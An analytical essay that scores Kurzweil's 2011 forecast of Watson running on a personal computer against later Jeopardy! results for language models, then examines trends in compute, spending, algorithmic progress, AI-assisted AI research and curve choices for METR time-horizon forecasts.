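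Memory was another obstacle. Watson kept its whole library in 16 terabytes of memory because reading from disks would have been too slow. Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3 would have easily beaten IBM Watson on Jeopardy! (probably)*, quotes an IBM statement that the text and databases came to less than one terabyte and that the cluster held many duplicates for speed. One machine could do without the duplicates, but one terabyte was still far more memory than a home computer had in 2021. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the amount of GPU memory a dollar buys grew by only 9 to 11 percent a year, so it would less than triple in a decade. Watson used ordinary server memory, so this rate doesn't apply to it directly, but it does show that one component can improve much more slowly than a single figure for "computing" would suggest.

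### Language models on *Jeopardy!* clues

There is little good evidence from around 2021 on the separate question of whether any program on a personal computer could answer *Jeopardy!* clues as well as Watson. The closest evidence comes from QANTA, a question-answering system that the computer scientist Jordan Boyd-Graber and others developed for quizbowl, in which players can interrupt a long question as soon as they know the answer. QANTA used neural networks and needed much less hardware than Watson, according to Terp, the University of Maryland's magazine. After a contest in 2019, one of its human opponents thought his side would win about 60 percent of rematches. This suggests that QANTA played quizbowl well on modest hardware, but the result can't be converted into a score on *Jeopardy!* clues.

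In February 2022 Thompson claimed that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would "probably" have beaten Watson. But GPT-3 was far too large to run on a home computer.

The first careful comparison used two chatbots that ran in their owners' data centres. In *An analysis of Watson vs. BARD vs. ChatGPT*, O'Leary (2023) gave Google's Bard and OpenAI's ChatGPT the clues from the 2011 match. Watson had answered 75.4 percent of all the clues correctly, and 94.1 percent of the clues on which it had high confidence. Both chatbots were about as accurate as Watson on the high-confidence clues, but they sometimes gave conflicting answers when O'Leary repeated a clue.

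Looney (2024), in *Let's Play Jeopardy! with LLMs*, tested more models on many more clues. He started from a public collection of over 200,000 clues and removed those with links to pictures or sound. Each model answered 2,000 randomly chosen clues, seeing only the category, the clue and one worked example from another clue. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo compared each response with the official answer, and Looney estimated that about 1 percent of its judgments were wrong.

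| Model | Correct, out of 2,000 | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.2% | OpenAI's servers |
| GPT-4o | 95.9% | OpenAI's servers |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with extra training on clues | 92.8% | OpenAI's servers |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.6% | OpenAI's servers |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 89.5% | Amazon's servers |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, with old clues to consult | 78.4% | Home computer, with help from OpenAI's servers |
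| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 62.9% | Home computer |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 59.8% | Home computer |

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a measure of the model's size. The graphics card in Looney's home computer had 12 gigabytes of memory, enough for the small Llama models but not the large one.

The models had to answer every clue, so the fair comparison is with Watson's accuracy of about 67 percent in the 2010 tests. The larger models scored well above that. The small Llama 3 scored slightly below it, with a margin of error of about two points.

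The 78.4 percent result is harder to interpret. Looney let the model look up similar clues from before 2011 using an OpenAI service, and tested it only on clues from 2011 onward, while the other models answered clues from the whole collection. The code he published may also have a bug, because it leaves a placeholder in the prompt where the old clues should appear. If he ran that version, the model never saw the old clues, and something else caused the improvement.

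In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) later tested a model on far more clues. They gave a version of Qwen2.5-14B, a free model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024, all 529,939 clues in a collection covering 1984 to 2025. They stored each parameter in four bits, which reduced the model to a 9-gigabyte file, small enough for a graphics card like Looney's. The model got 67.0 percent right and typically took 0.83 seconds per clue. The scoring was stricter than Looney's because automatic text matching rejected some correct answers that were worded differently.

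Noever and McKee also gave five small models a balanced sample of 1,384 clues, this time adding a second check for correct answers that the text matching had missed. Scores ranged from 58.2 percent for Microsoft's Phi-3-14B to 73.9 percent for a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Meta's Llama 3.1, with only 8 billion parameters, got 67.9 percent, beating the larger Phi-3. They compare these scores with the 75.4 percent that O'Leary reported for Watson, but the match had only about 120 clues, so that percentage has a margin of error of roughly eight points. I think the 2010 figure of 67 percent is the better benchmark, and by that standard the small models have caught up with Watson.

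They may still not play at a champion's level, because that also takes good confidence estimates. Suppose a model would get 67 of every 100 clues right if it answered them all. To match the 85 percent precision that Watson reached when attempting 70 percent of clues, it would have to include about 60 of those 67 among the 70 it attempts. Neither Looney nor Noever and McKee tested whether a small model's confidence estimates are good enough to do this. The Qwen model also did much worse on Final Jeopardy clues, which often decide close games, getting 48 percent right.

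### Clues the models may have seen

The clues and their answers have been on the public web for years, and language models learn from web text. A model could repeat a memorised answer without being able to answer a new clue. Looney's benchmark has no protection against this, and O'Leary's clues had been public for twelve years.

Noever and McKee checked for memorisation by scoring the Qwen model separately on 8,950 clues that aired after its training data ended. It answered 65.0 percent correctly, only two percentage points less than on the full collection. Its accuracy also barely changed across broadcast years from the late 1990s on. If memorised clues explained most of the score, it should have dropped sharply on the new ones. The later clues could still have asked about facts that featured in earlier ones, but human quiz players also answer new questions about familiar facts.

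They repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model from Anthropic, which scored 96 percent on 300 clues from the collection and 95 percent on 300 later ones. This is weaker evidence because Opus 4.8 is newer than the Qwen model and may have seen some of the later clues, which postdate the Qwen model's training data.

By Thompson's count, Watson answered 66 clues correctly and nine incorrectly in the match, though it had not seen any of them before. This contradicts Noever and McKee's claim, which they did not test, that Watson would by design score zero on clues written after it was built. Watson's fixed library did prevent it from knowing about later events, but a language model without web access has the same limitation.

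### How the forecast did

The forecast was wrong about hardware. A dollar bought perhaps 17 times as much computing in 2021 as in 2011, not 1,000 times as much, and running Watson's software unchanged would still have required about $180,000 of equipment.

The date for one server is harder to score. IBM announced in 2013 that a commercial version of Watson could run on a single server, five years ahead of Kurzweil's date. Two years of better chips can't account for a ninetyfold reduction in servers, so most of it must have come from changes to the software or from a less demanding task. The announcement also wasn't a test of whether this version could answer *Jeopardy!* clues at the speed the game requires.

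The ability reached personal computers by 2024, three or four years later than forecast, through a different method. DeepQA searched and scored afresh for every clue, whereas a language model does most of its computation during training and stores what it has learned in its parameters. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which no home computer could have done. But the trained model fitted into 9 gigabytes, about 1,800 times less than Watson's memory, so the new method solved the memory problem that cheaper hardware had barely reduced.

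Some people in 2011 recognized that hardware was only part of the problem. Matthias Scheutz, who ran a robotics laboratory at Tufts University, told The Robot Report that the architecture of intelligent systems (how their components work together) had advanced much less than the hardware. He called Watson a breakthrough but doubted that its technology could give a robot natural conversation. A forecaster who agreed with him might have predicted slow progress, which would have been correct for DeepQA but too pessimistic for the field as a whole.

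Kurzweil's date was more accurate than his reasoning justified because two errors partly cancelled. He overestimated how fast hardware would improve, and he did not allow for a better method. If he had used the measured doubling time and changed nothing else, he would have forecast Watson on a personal computer for about 2035, eleven years too late. There is no reason to expect errors to cancel in other forecasts.

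The Robot Report added that cloud computing might give the public bursts of Watson-like performance even sooner than a personal computer could. Cloud computing did get there sooner. O'Leary's results show that anyone with a web browser had such performance by 2023, though that was also after the original ten years.

Kurzweil made two other predictions in the letter. He expected search engines to gain the kind of language understanding that Watson had shown, and this has largely happened. In 2024, for example, Google began placing answers written by a language model above its links for ordinary users. He also expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. That deadline is still three years away.

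## Separating hardware, software and spending

Kurzweil's forecast for Watson on a personal computer used a single rate, one doubling a year, for a process with several causes. AI systems improve because chips get better, companies buy more of them, and researchers find methods that need fewer calculations. Each cause has its own rate and limit. Anyone who extends only the combined trend assumes, often without noticing, that all the causes will continue for the whole ten years.

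Gains from spending, hardware and software multiply together. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, grows when developers spend more and when each dollar buys more calculations. Algorithmic progress reduces the training compute needed to reach a given ability. If training compute grows fivefold in a year while methods become three times as efficient, developers have the equivalent of 15 times as much training compute as a year earlier. Researchers call this combined quantity effective compute.

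Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites four- to fivefold growth a year since 2010, but warns that data on models since 2024 are scarce.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) tracked the machines used to train AI models. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year because new ones had more and faster chips. Their power use and hardware cost both doubled every year. Training compute grew faster than the machines' performance, partly because developers ran training for longer. Training runs can't keep getting longer for a decade, because a run that takes years would produce a model built with outdated methods.

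Spending by the companies that buy most of the hardware has grown almost as fast as the cost of the leading machines. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The table shows what each rate would produce if it lasted ten years.

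| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.35x | 20x |
| Capital spending of the four companies | 1.77x | 302x |
| Power use of the leading machine | 2x | 1,024x |
| Performance of the leading machine | 2.5x | 9,500x |
| Algorithmic efficiency, low estimate | 3x | 59,000x |
| Training compute of leading models | 5x | 9.8 million x |

The first row uses the middle of the range that Epoch AI and Del Sozzo et al. measured for graphics processors. This is the slowest rate in the table and the only one that would continue without a larger budget or new ideas for software.

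### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3x to about 60x a year. Over ten years, the low estimate would multiply efficiency by about 59,000 and the high one by about 600 quadrillion, so the source of each estimate matters.

Estimates differ partly because they count different things. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, fell threefold a year. Estimates that also cover later stages, such as training on instructions and problems, are usually higher. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate 3.5x a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Ho of 10x. They also report that the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text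 fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5x a year.

The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on model size. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that pretraining became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the largest scale. If so, some of the apparent gains from better algorithms would not have appeared without larger budgets.

Another difficulty is deciding how much of a model's improvement to credit to its extra compute. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

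*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from families of models that share the same methods and differ only in compute, then attributed the remaining progress to *b*. The yearly efficiency gain is *e* raised to the power Δ*b*/*k*, where Δ*b* is the rise in *b* over a year. With an average *k* of 0.168 and a Δ*b* of 0.297, this is about 6x.

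Because *k* is in an exponent, small errors in it have large effects on the estimated efficiency gain. Three model families, all from Meta's Llama series, gave values of *k* from 0.12 to 0.20 and efficiency gains from 4x to 20x. Allowing for statistical error widened the range of gains to between 1x and 50x.

The estimate also depends on the choice of models. When Ho and colleagues looked at the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose from 6x to 9x. Aaron Scher's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a similar approach with models from 2023 to 2025 and arrives at 16x to 60x. This is the rate at which developers learn to reproduce an existing ability with less compute, sometimes with help from the larger models that had it first. It is a good guide to when an ability will reach a home computer,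 but not to when a new ability will appear, because developers who can copy last year's best model with a sixtieth of the compute can't necessarily build one that is sixty times further ahead.

A higher estimate of algorithmic progress also isn't a reason to expect faster progress overall. The estimates divide the same past improvement in AI differently between compute and methods, and the division starts to matter when either compute growth or progress in methods slows.

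### Spending cannot compound for ten years

If the four companies' spending grew by 77 percent a year for ten more years, it would reach

$725 billion × 1.77¹⁰ ≈ $219 trillion

a year in 2036. The International Monetary Fund puts world output in 2026 at a little over $120 trillion. Even if world output grew by 5 percent a year in dollar terms, it would be only about $200 trillion by then.

The trend would become hard to sustain much sooner. Their spending is now about 0.6 percent of world output. On the same assumptions, it would be almost 3 percent after three years and about 8 percent after five. Three percent is more than all governments together spend on their armed forces. Spending that much is possible, but investors would have to expect very large returns.

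AI could pay for its own growth by making the world richer. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their analysis but find little evidence for it so far. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The loop is easier to see within AI companies, where revenue has grown about threefold a year. But the companies still finance most of their spending with outside investment, so that spending could quickly stop growing if investors changed their minds.

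### Chips, electricity and training data

The supply of chips limits how much computing power money can buy. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from 2026 that the world's stock of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year. Training compute is growing faster, at fivefold a year, so the largest training runs are taking up a growing share of the stock. If both rates lasted ten years, that share would grow about 64-fold. A run that used 2 percent of the world's AI chips today would need more than all of them by 2036. Long before that, growth in training compute would have to slow to the growth rate of the chip stock.

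Electricity supply has kept up with the growth of the largest AI sites so far. The leading machine in Pilz and colleagues' data, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked its successor, Colossus 2, as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Power use more than tripled in a year and a half, slightly faster than the trend of doubling every year. Ten more yearly doublings would bring a single site to 970 gigawatts, roughly twice the average electricity use of the United States. Companies can spread a training run over several sites, which makes it easier to find grid connections but does not reduce the total power they need.

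Training data is harder to assess. The standard rule for pretraining is that data should grow with the square root of compute, so a fivefold increase in compute calls for about 2.2 times as much text. A developer who followed this rule, starting from the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba used for Qwen2.5 in 2024, would need 300 trillion within four years. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this is about all the usable public text people have written, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

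Models can also learn from text written by other models, or by practising on problems whose answers a program can check. This works best in fields like coding and mathematics. A shortage of human text might therefore slow some abilities and not others, which fits METR's finding in November 2026 that models did worse on tasks requiring judgment. Better methods may also need less data. Cunningham and colleagues note that Ho's 2024 paper attributes most algorithmic progress to such improvements, which would make running out of text less serious.

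### If spending stops growing in year three or five

Suppose spending grows at its present pace for three or five years and then stays level. Computing still gets cheaper after that, so training compute grows by 1.35x a year instead of 5x. The rest of the trend depends on algorithmic progress.

The next table shows how many years of progress at today's pace would fit into the ten years. It assumes that capability rises by the same amount each time effective compute grows by a given factor, which is roughly what Ho and colleagues found. In the last column, algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as growth in training compute.

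| Spending stops growing | Algorithms stay at 3x a year | Algorithms stay at 10x a year | Algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| After year five | 7.6 years | 8.3 years | 5.9 years |
| After year three | 6.6 years | 7.7 years | 4.3 years |

If spending stayed level, the stock of chips would still grow for a while, because companies would be buying more chips than they needed to replace old ones. This growth would add at most about half a year to any figure in the table.

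In the first column, progress continues at about half its present pace after spending levels off. Ho and colleagues reach a similar result from their own data. They estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year (possibly anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5) instead of 0.55 if training compute were held constant.

The last column is included because researchers test new methods by training models, which takes a great deal of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that did not end up in a product.

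Whitfill and colleagues built a forecast on this dependence. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments. If compute for training and for experiments grow at the same rate, then

growth of time horizon = *γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute.

Here *γ* is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1 percent more effective compute, and *λ*/*β* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1 percent more experimental compute. Because *γ*, *λ* and *β* are constants, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

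They then applied the formula to OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. A slowdown delays distant milestones most because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows.

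The evidence for this is limited. Whitfill and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute in two model families. But the models in each family share the same algorithms, so this tests *γ* and not the more controversial assumption that better algorithms require ever more compute. METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), takes a middle position, predicting that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat and that companies will partly make up for this by investing more in algorithms. A forecaster without a strong view could use the first and last columns of the table as a range.

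### Allen's complexity brake and Kurzweil's reply

In October 2011, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that software could not keep pace with hardware. They wrote that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns only described past progress, and that such laws "work until they don't". They thought that human-level software required a scientific understanding of cognition, and that better hardware would not supply it.

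They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their statement that "truly significant conceptual breakthroughs don't arrive when predicted". The former IBM executive Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who sided with Allen, quotes their conclusion that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

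Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes his main arguments:

- Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. In the same way, individual projects are unpredictable while the overall trend in computing is smooth.
- Allen's objection applies to single methods and not to the overall trend, because the approaching end of one method pushes researchers toward the next.
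- The brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen suggested, because the genome that contains it holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information. Much of the brain consists of repeated patterns.

Kurzweil also pointed to linear programming, a mathematical technique for planning production and transport, which better algorithms had sped up 43,000-fold in 15 years. His example was exceptional. Sorting algorithms, for example, had improved far less.

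Fifteen years later, Allen's central premise looks wrong for many abilities. Language models answer questions and write programs, and their builders did not first have to work out how the human mind does either. AI Impacts had already noted that Allen's essay gave too little support to show that progress would be too slow, and that comparable measures of progress were missing. By the measures available now, pretraining has become about three times as efficient each year, while Kurzweil's hand-picked example works out to only a doubling each year.

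Allen was more perceptive about the flaws in the AI of 2011. He observed that people acquire general knowledge first and add specialised knowledge later, whereas AI researchers built narrow systems and tried to combine them. Watson, which combined many separate scoring programs, was the only example of this approach that he thought might have promise. The method that succeeded follows the order he described for people, pretraining models on general text before training them on particular tasks.

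Economists have measured a form of the complexity brake in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where a steady rate of improvement takes an ever-growing research effort. The same seems to be true of AI, where Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Companies overcame the brake by hiring more people and buying more chips for experiments. If their budgets stop growing, the brake could slow progress as Allen expected.

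Kurzweil was right that a new method would replace the old one, but his comparison with gases is weak. A gas is predictable because it contains an enormous number of molecules that move independently, whereas AI progress depends on a few companies' budgets and occasional large advances. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year, probably because of the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Kurzweil's genome argument is also inconclusive, because a short design can still be very hard to find.

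### AI research done by AI

If AI systems can do research on AI, they become a fourth cause of progress that could strengthen as they improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) identifies how much AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. The past trend already includes whatever help AI has given, so a forecaster who adds acceleration to it needs a reason to think that help will grow.

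Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep speeding up without any growth in staff or computing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three numbers to be greater than one:

1. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be a tripling each year, so this is 1.
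2. The proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. The number of index points gained for each proportional increase in algorithmic efficiency, which they put at 6.5. A 1 percent rise in efficiency thus adds 0.065 points.

The second number therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported productivity gains that it has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6. In this model, a 1 percent gain in efficiency eventually leads to a further 0.6 percent, then about 0.35 percent, and so on until the effect dies out. AI makes research faster, but progress would still slow if companies stopped adding people and chips.

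The conclusion depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls from 15 percent to 9.4 percent, almost exactly the estimated value. At tenfold it falls to 7.3 percent, and the condition is met. The threshold could also be higher than 15 percent, if research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

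The 9 percent is also uncertain. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a figure of about 4 for its own staff. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has recently been growing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), two of them describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft.

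Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is already speeding up the company's work but that a system able to develop its own successor is "not there yet". Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR's November estimate of the speed-up on Anthropic's index is compatible with either a doubling or a much smaller increase. A faster pace would not by itself show that AI was the cause, because more spending on chips and staff could have the same effect.

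Even strong feedback might be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45 percent, but further improvements to it can never bring the total reduction above half. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, since AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the AI agent to a robot helping with an apple harvest, to capture the common observation that agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit.

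METR predicted in 2025 that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. Its measurements were approaching that range in 2026 when its test suite ran short of hard tasks. The most useful evidence would now have to come from AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues could find no data on how much of their research budgets these companies spend on running AI models. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the research AI is doing.

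## Choosing between a straight line, an exponential and an S-curve

AI companies cannot raise their spending by 75% every year for another decade, so a slowdown at some point is likely. Past results don't show when it will come. A forecaster has to choose a curve to extend them, and several curves can fit the same results but give very different forecasts.

### The three formulas

If *y* is the quantity to forecast and *t* is time, the curves are:

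- straight line: *y* = *a* + *bt*
- exponential: *y* = *a* e^(*rt*)
- S-curve: *y* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

In the straight line and the exponential, *a* is the starting value. The straight line gains *b* each year, and the exponential doubles every (ln 2)/*r* years. The S-curve has a ceiling, *K*, and a turning point (or inflection point), *m*, where *y* reaches half the ceiling and the yearly gains stop growing and start to shrink.

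Long before the turning point, the exponential term in the S-curve's denominator is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and the formula becomes

*y* ≈ *K* e^(−*rm*) × e^(*rt*).

Well before its turning point *m*, a logistic S-curve with ceiling *K* and growth rate *r* is approximately an exponential with a starting value of *K* e^(−*rm*). Early data can be used to estimate that starting value and *r*, but not *K* and *m* separately. If the ceiling were twice as high and the turning point came one doubling time later, the early part of the curve would look almost the same.

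An S-curve falls below the exponential it started on by exactly the fraction *y*/*K*. At 1 percent of its ceiling it is 1 percent below the exponential, and at 10 percent it is 10 percent below. The next table shows an invented time horizon that starts at about one hour and at first doubles every six months.

| Years | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling of 1,000 hours | S-curve, ceiling of 100 hours |
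|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 16 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 4 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After two years, the three curves are within 15 percent of each other. METR's time-horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so nobody could tell the curves apart at that stage. After five years, the highest curve is 11 times the lowest.

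METR gives two reasons for fitting an exponential rather than an S-curve to its data. The first is that small changes in early data can greatly change the S-curve's fitted ceiling. The second is that growth has shown no sign of slowing. The second reason is weaker, because an S-curve far below its ceiling wouldn't show any sign of slowing either.

S-curves are more useful when the ceiling is known from a source other than the data being fitted. In an epidemic, the number of people who can catch the disease limits the number of cases. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to time horizons has to infer the ceiling from the data, and can't estimate it well until growth has visibly slowed.

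### A test on METR's figures

METR's record is long enough to test the simpler curves. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet 713 days later, on 24 February 2025. In January 2026 METR estimated the two models' 50 percent time horizons at 3.5 and 60 minutes. Suppose a forecaster had used only these two results to predict the horizon of a leading model on 5 February 2026, 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release.

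A fixed-ability forecast stays at 60 minutes. A straight line adds 56.5 × 346/713, or about 27 minutes. An exponential through both points doubles every 174 days and reaches

60 × (60/3.5)^(346/713) ≈ 240 minutes.

METR's original paper gave a slower doubling time of about seven months. Taken as 207 days, it leads to about 190 minutes.

| Forecast for 5 February 2026 | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Fixed ability | 60 |
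| Straight line | 87 |
| Exponential, doubling every 207 days | 190 |
| Exponential through both points | 240 |
| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on that day, and METR estimated its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. The exponential through both points was too low by a factor of three, and the straight line by a factor of eight. The exponential would have reached 12 hours in November 2026, and the straight line in late 2047.

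The figures aren't quite comparable. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, according to a post on METR's modelling assumptions (2026). The figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but those for the two older models don't. This can't explain the gap, because without the correction the estimate for Opus 4.6 would have been higher, at up to 15 hours.

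Other choices matter more. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out reduces Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Using other reasonable success curves lowers it by up to 35 percent. Allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths might lower it by about 30 percent, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent. Any one of these changes leaves the horizon above 4 hours. Several together could lower it to the exponential forecast, but are unlikely to lower it to the straight-line forecast.

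The two starting points are also uncertain. METR's 95 percent intervals run from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With GPT-4 at the bottom of its interval and Claude at the top, the exponential would have given about 810 minutes, more than METR measured, while the straight line would still have given only about 157 minutes. The test is therefore strong evidence against the straight line, but it doesn't prove that growth was faster than exponential.

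Checking the forecasts against GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, avoids the problem with the correction because all three values come from the same table. For its release date, the exponential gives 115 minutes and the straight line gives 73, but METR measured 214. There was reason to expect the exponential to be too high, since much of the rise from 3.5 to 60 minutes was in the range that Nguyen and Fithian found unusually easy.

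The choice of past period mattered about as much as the choice of curve, and a better forecast was available in 2025. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, noted that growth might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, according to the later post *METR Time Horizons*. Starting from 60 minutes, that gives 290 to 830 minutes for February 2026, a range that includes METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. But the paper put little confidence in the faster trend because the trend rested on only seven leading models. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors wrote in a post on the method's limits that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, which is one doubling every three and a half months (METR, 2026).

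### The Wharton S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes a case for the S-curve. It appeared four days after the release of Opus 4.6, before METR had published its result for that model. The paper uses METR's horizons for 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that an S-curve fitted to its data would not reach its turning point until far in the future. Ge and colleagues found a turning point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote.

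They also proposed an explanation. Language models had improved first through more data and larger size, and then through training in reasoning. Ge and colleagues multiplied the two:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning).

Here "base" is ability without reasoning, and the reasoning term is zero for models not trained to reason. The constants *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set how much each part contributes. In the main version, both parts follow S-curves over time. Growth in the base part began to slow on 21 November 2024, soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and growth in the reasoning part was projected to begin slowing on 6 June 2026. Total ability could keep growing quickly between those dates because reasoning was still improving.

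Ge and colleagues also prove a general result about a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. The product grows exponentially while all the curves are far below their ceilings. Each curve stops contributing to growth after its turning point, so growth slows in stages and ends soon after the last turning point. For much of that time, a chart of the product could look exponential.

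Kurzweil has a more optimistic version of this picture, in which one method succeeds another. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes this as a "cascade of S-curves". Ge and colleagues assume no further method on the scale of reasoning. The formula can't show whether to expect one, and they say that is a question for people who know the field.

They compare how well the curves fit using the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between each curve and METR's horizons. Its square root is a typical error in minutes.

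| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 511.80 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The single S-curve appears to fit far better than the others, but it has three adjustable numbers where METR's exponential has two, and Ge and colleagues measured every error on the same data they had used for fitting. The curves were also fitted in different ways. The product of exponentials, in the last row, does much worse than METR's exponential, although it becomes a single exponential when *γ*₂ is zero and so should fit at least as well. This is because Ge and colleagues fitted the product to the models' results on individual tasks, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of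 the horizons. The table measures squared error in minutes, and only the single S-curve was fitted to minimise that.

### Why raw minutes favour a recent turning point

Fitting a curve to raw minutes gives the latest models nearly all the influence on the fit. On METR's older task suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 173 minutes. A curve that put GPT-4 at ten seconds would be wrong by a factor of more than 30 but would add less than 2 to the mean squared error over 15 models. A 10 percent miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would add 20.

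The fit of the S-curve therefore depended mainly on the models of 2025. On the older suite, the leading horizons that year were 56 minutes in February, 94 in April, 109 in July, 138 in August and 173 in November. They rise almost in a straight line, and an S-curve is nearly straight around its turning point. A program that minimises errors measured in minutes will place the turning point among those models, even if the curve then fits the first four years poorly.

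If we fit the curves to the logarithms of METR's time horizons, an error by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. The 15 models then have roughly equal influence, and the choice of curve depends on whether the percentage growth rate is falling. On an S-curve, that rate has fallen to half its early value by the turning point, whereas METR's horizons had been growing faster since 2024.

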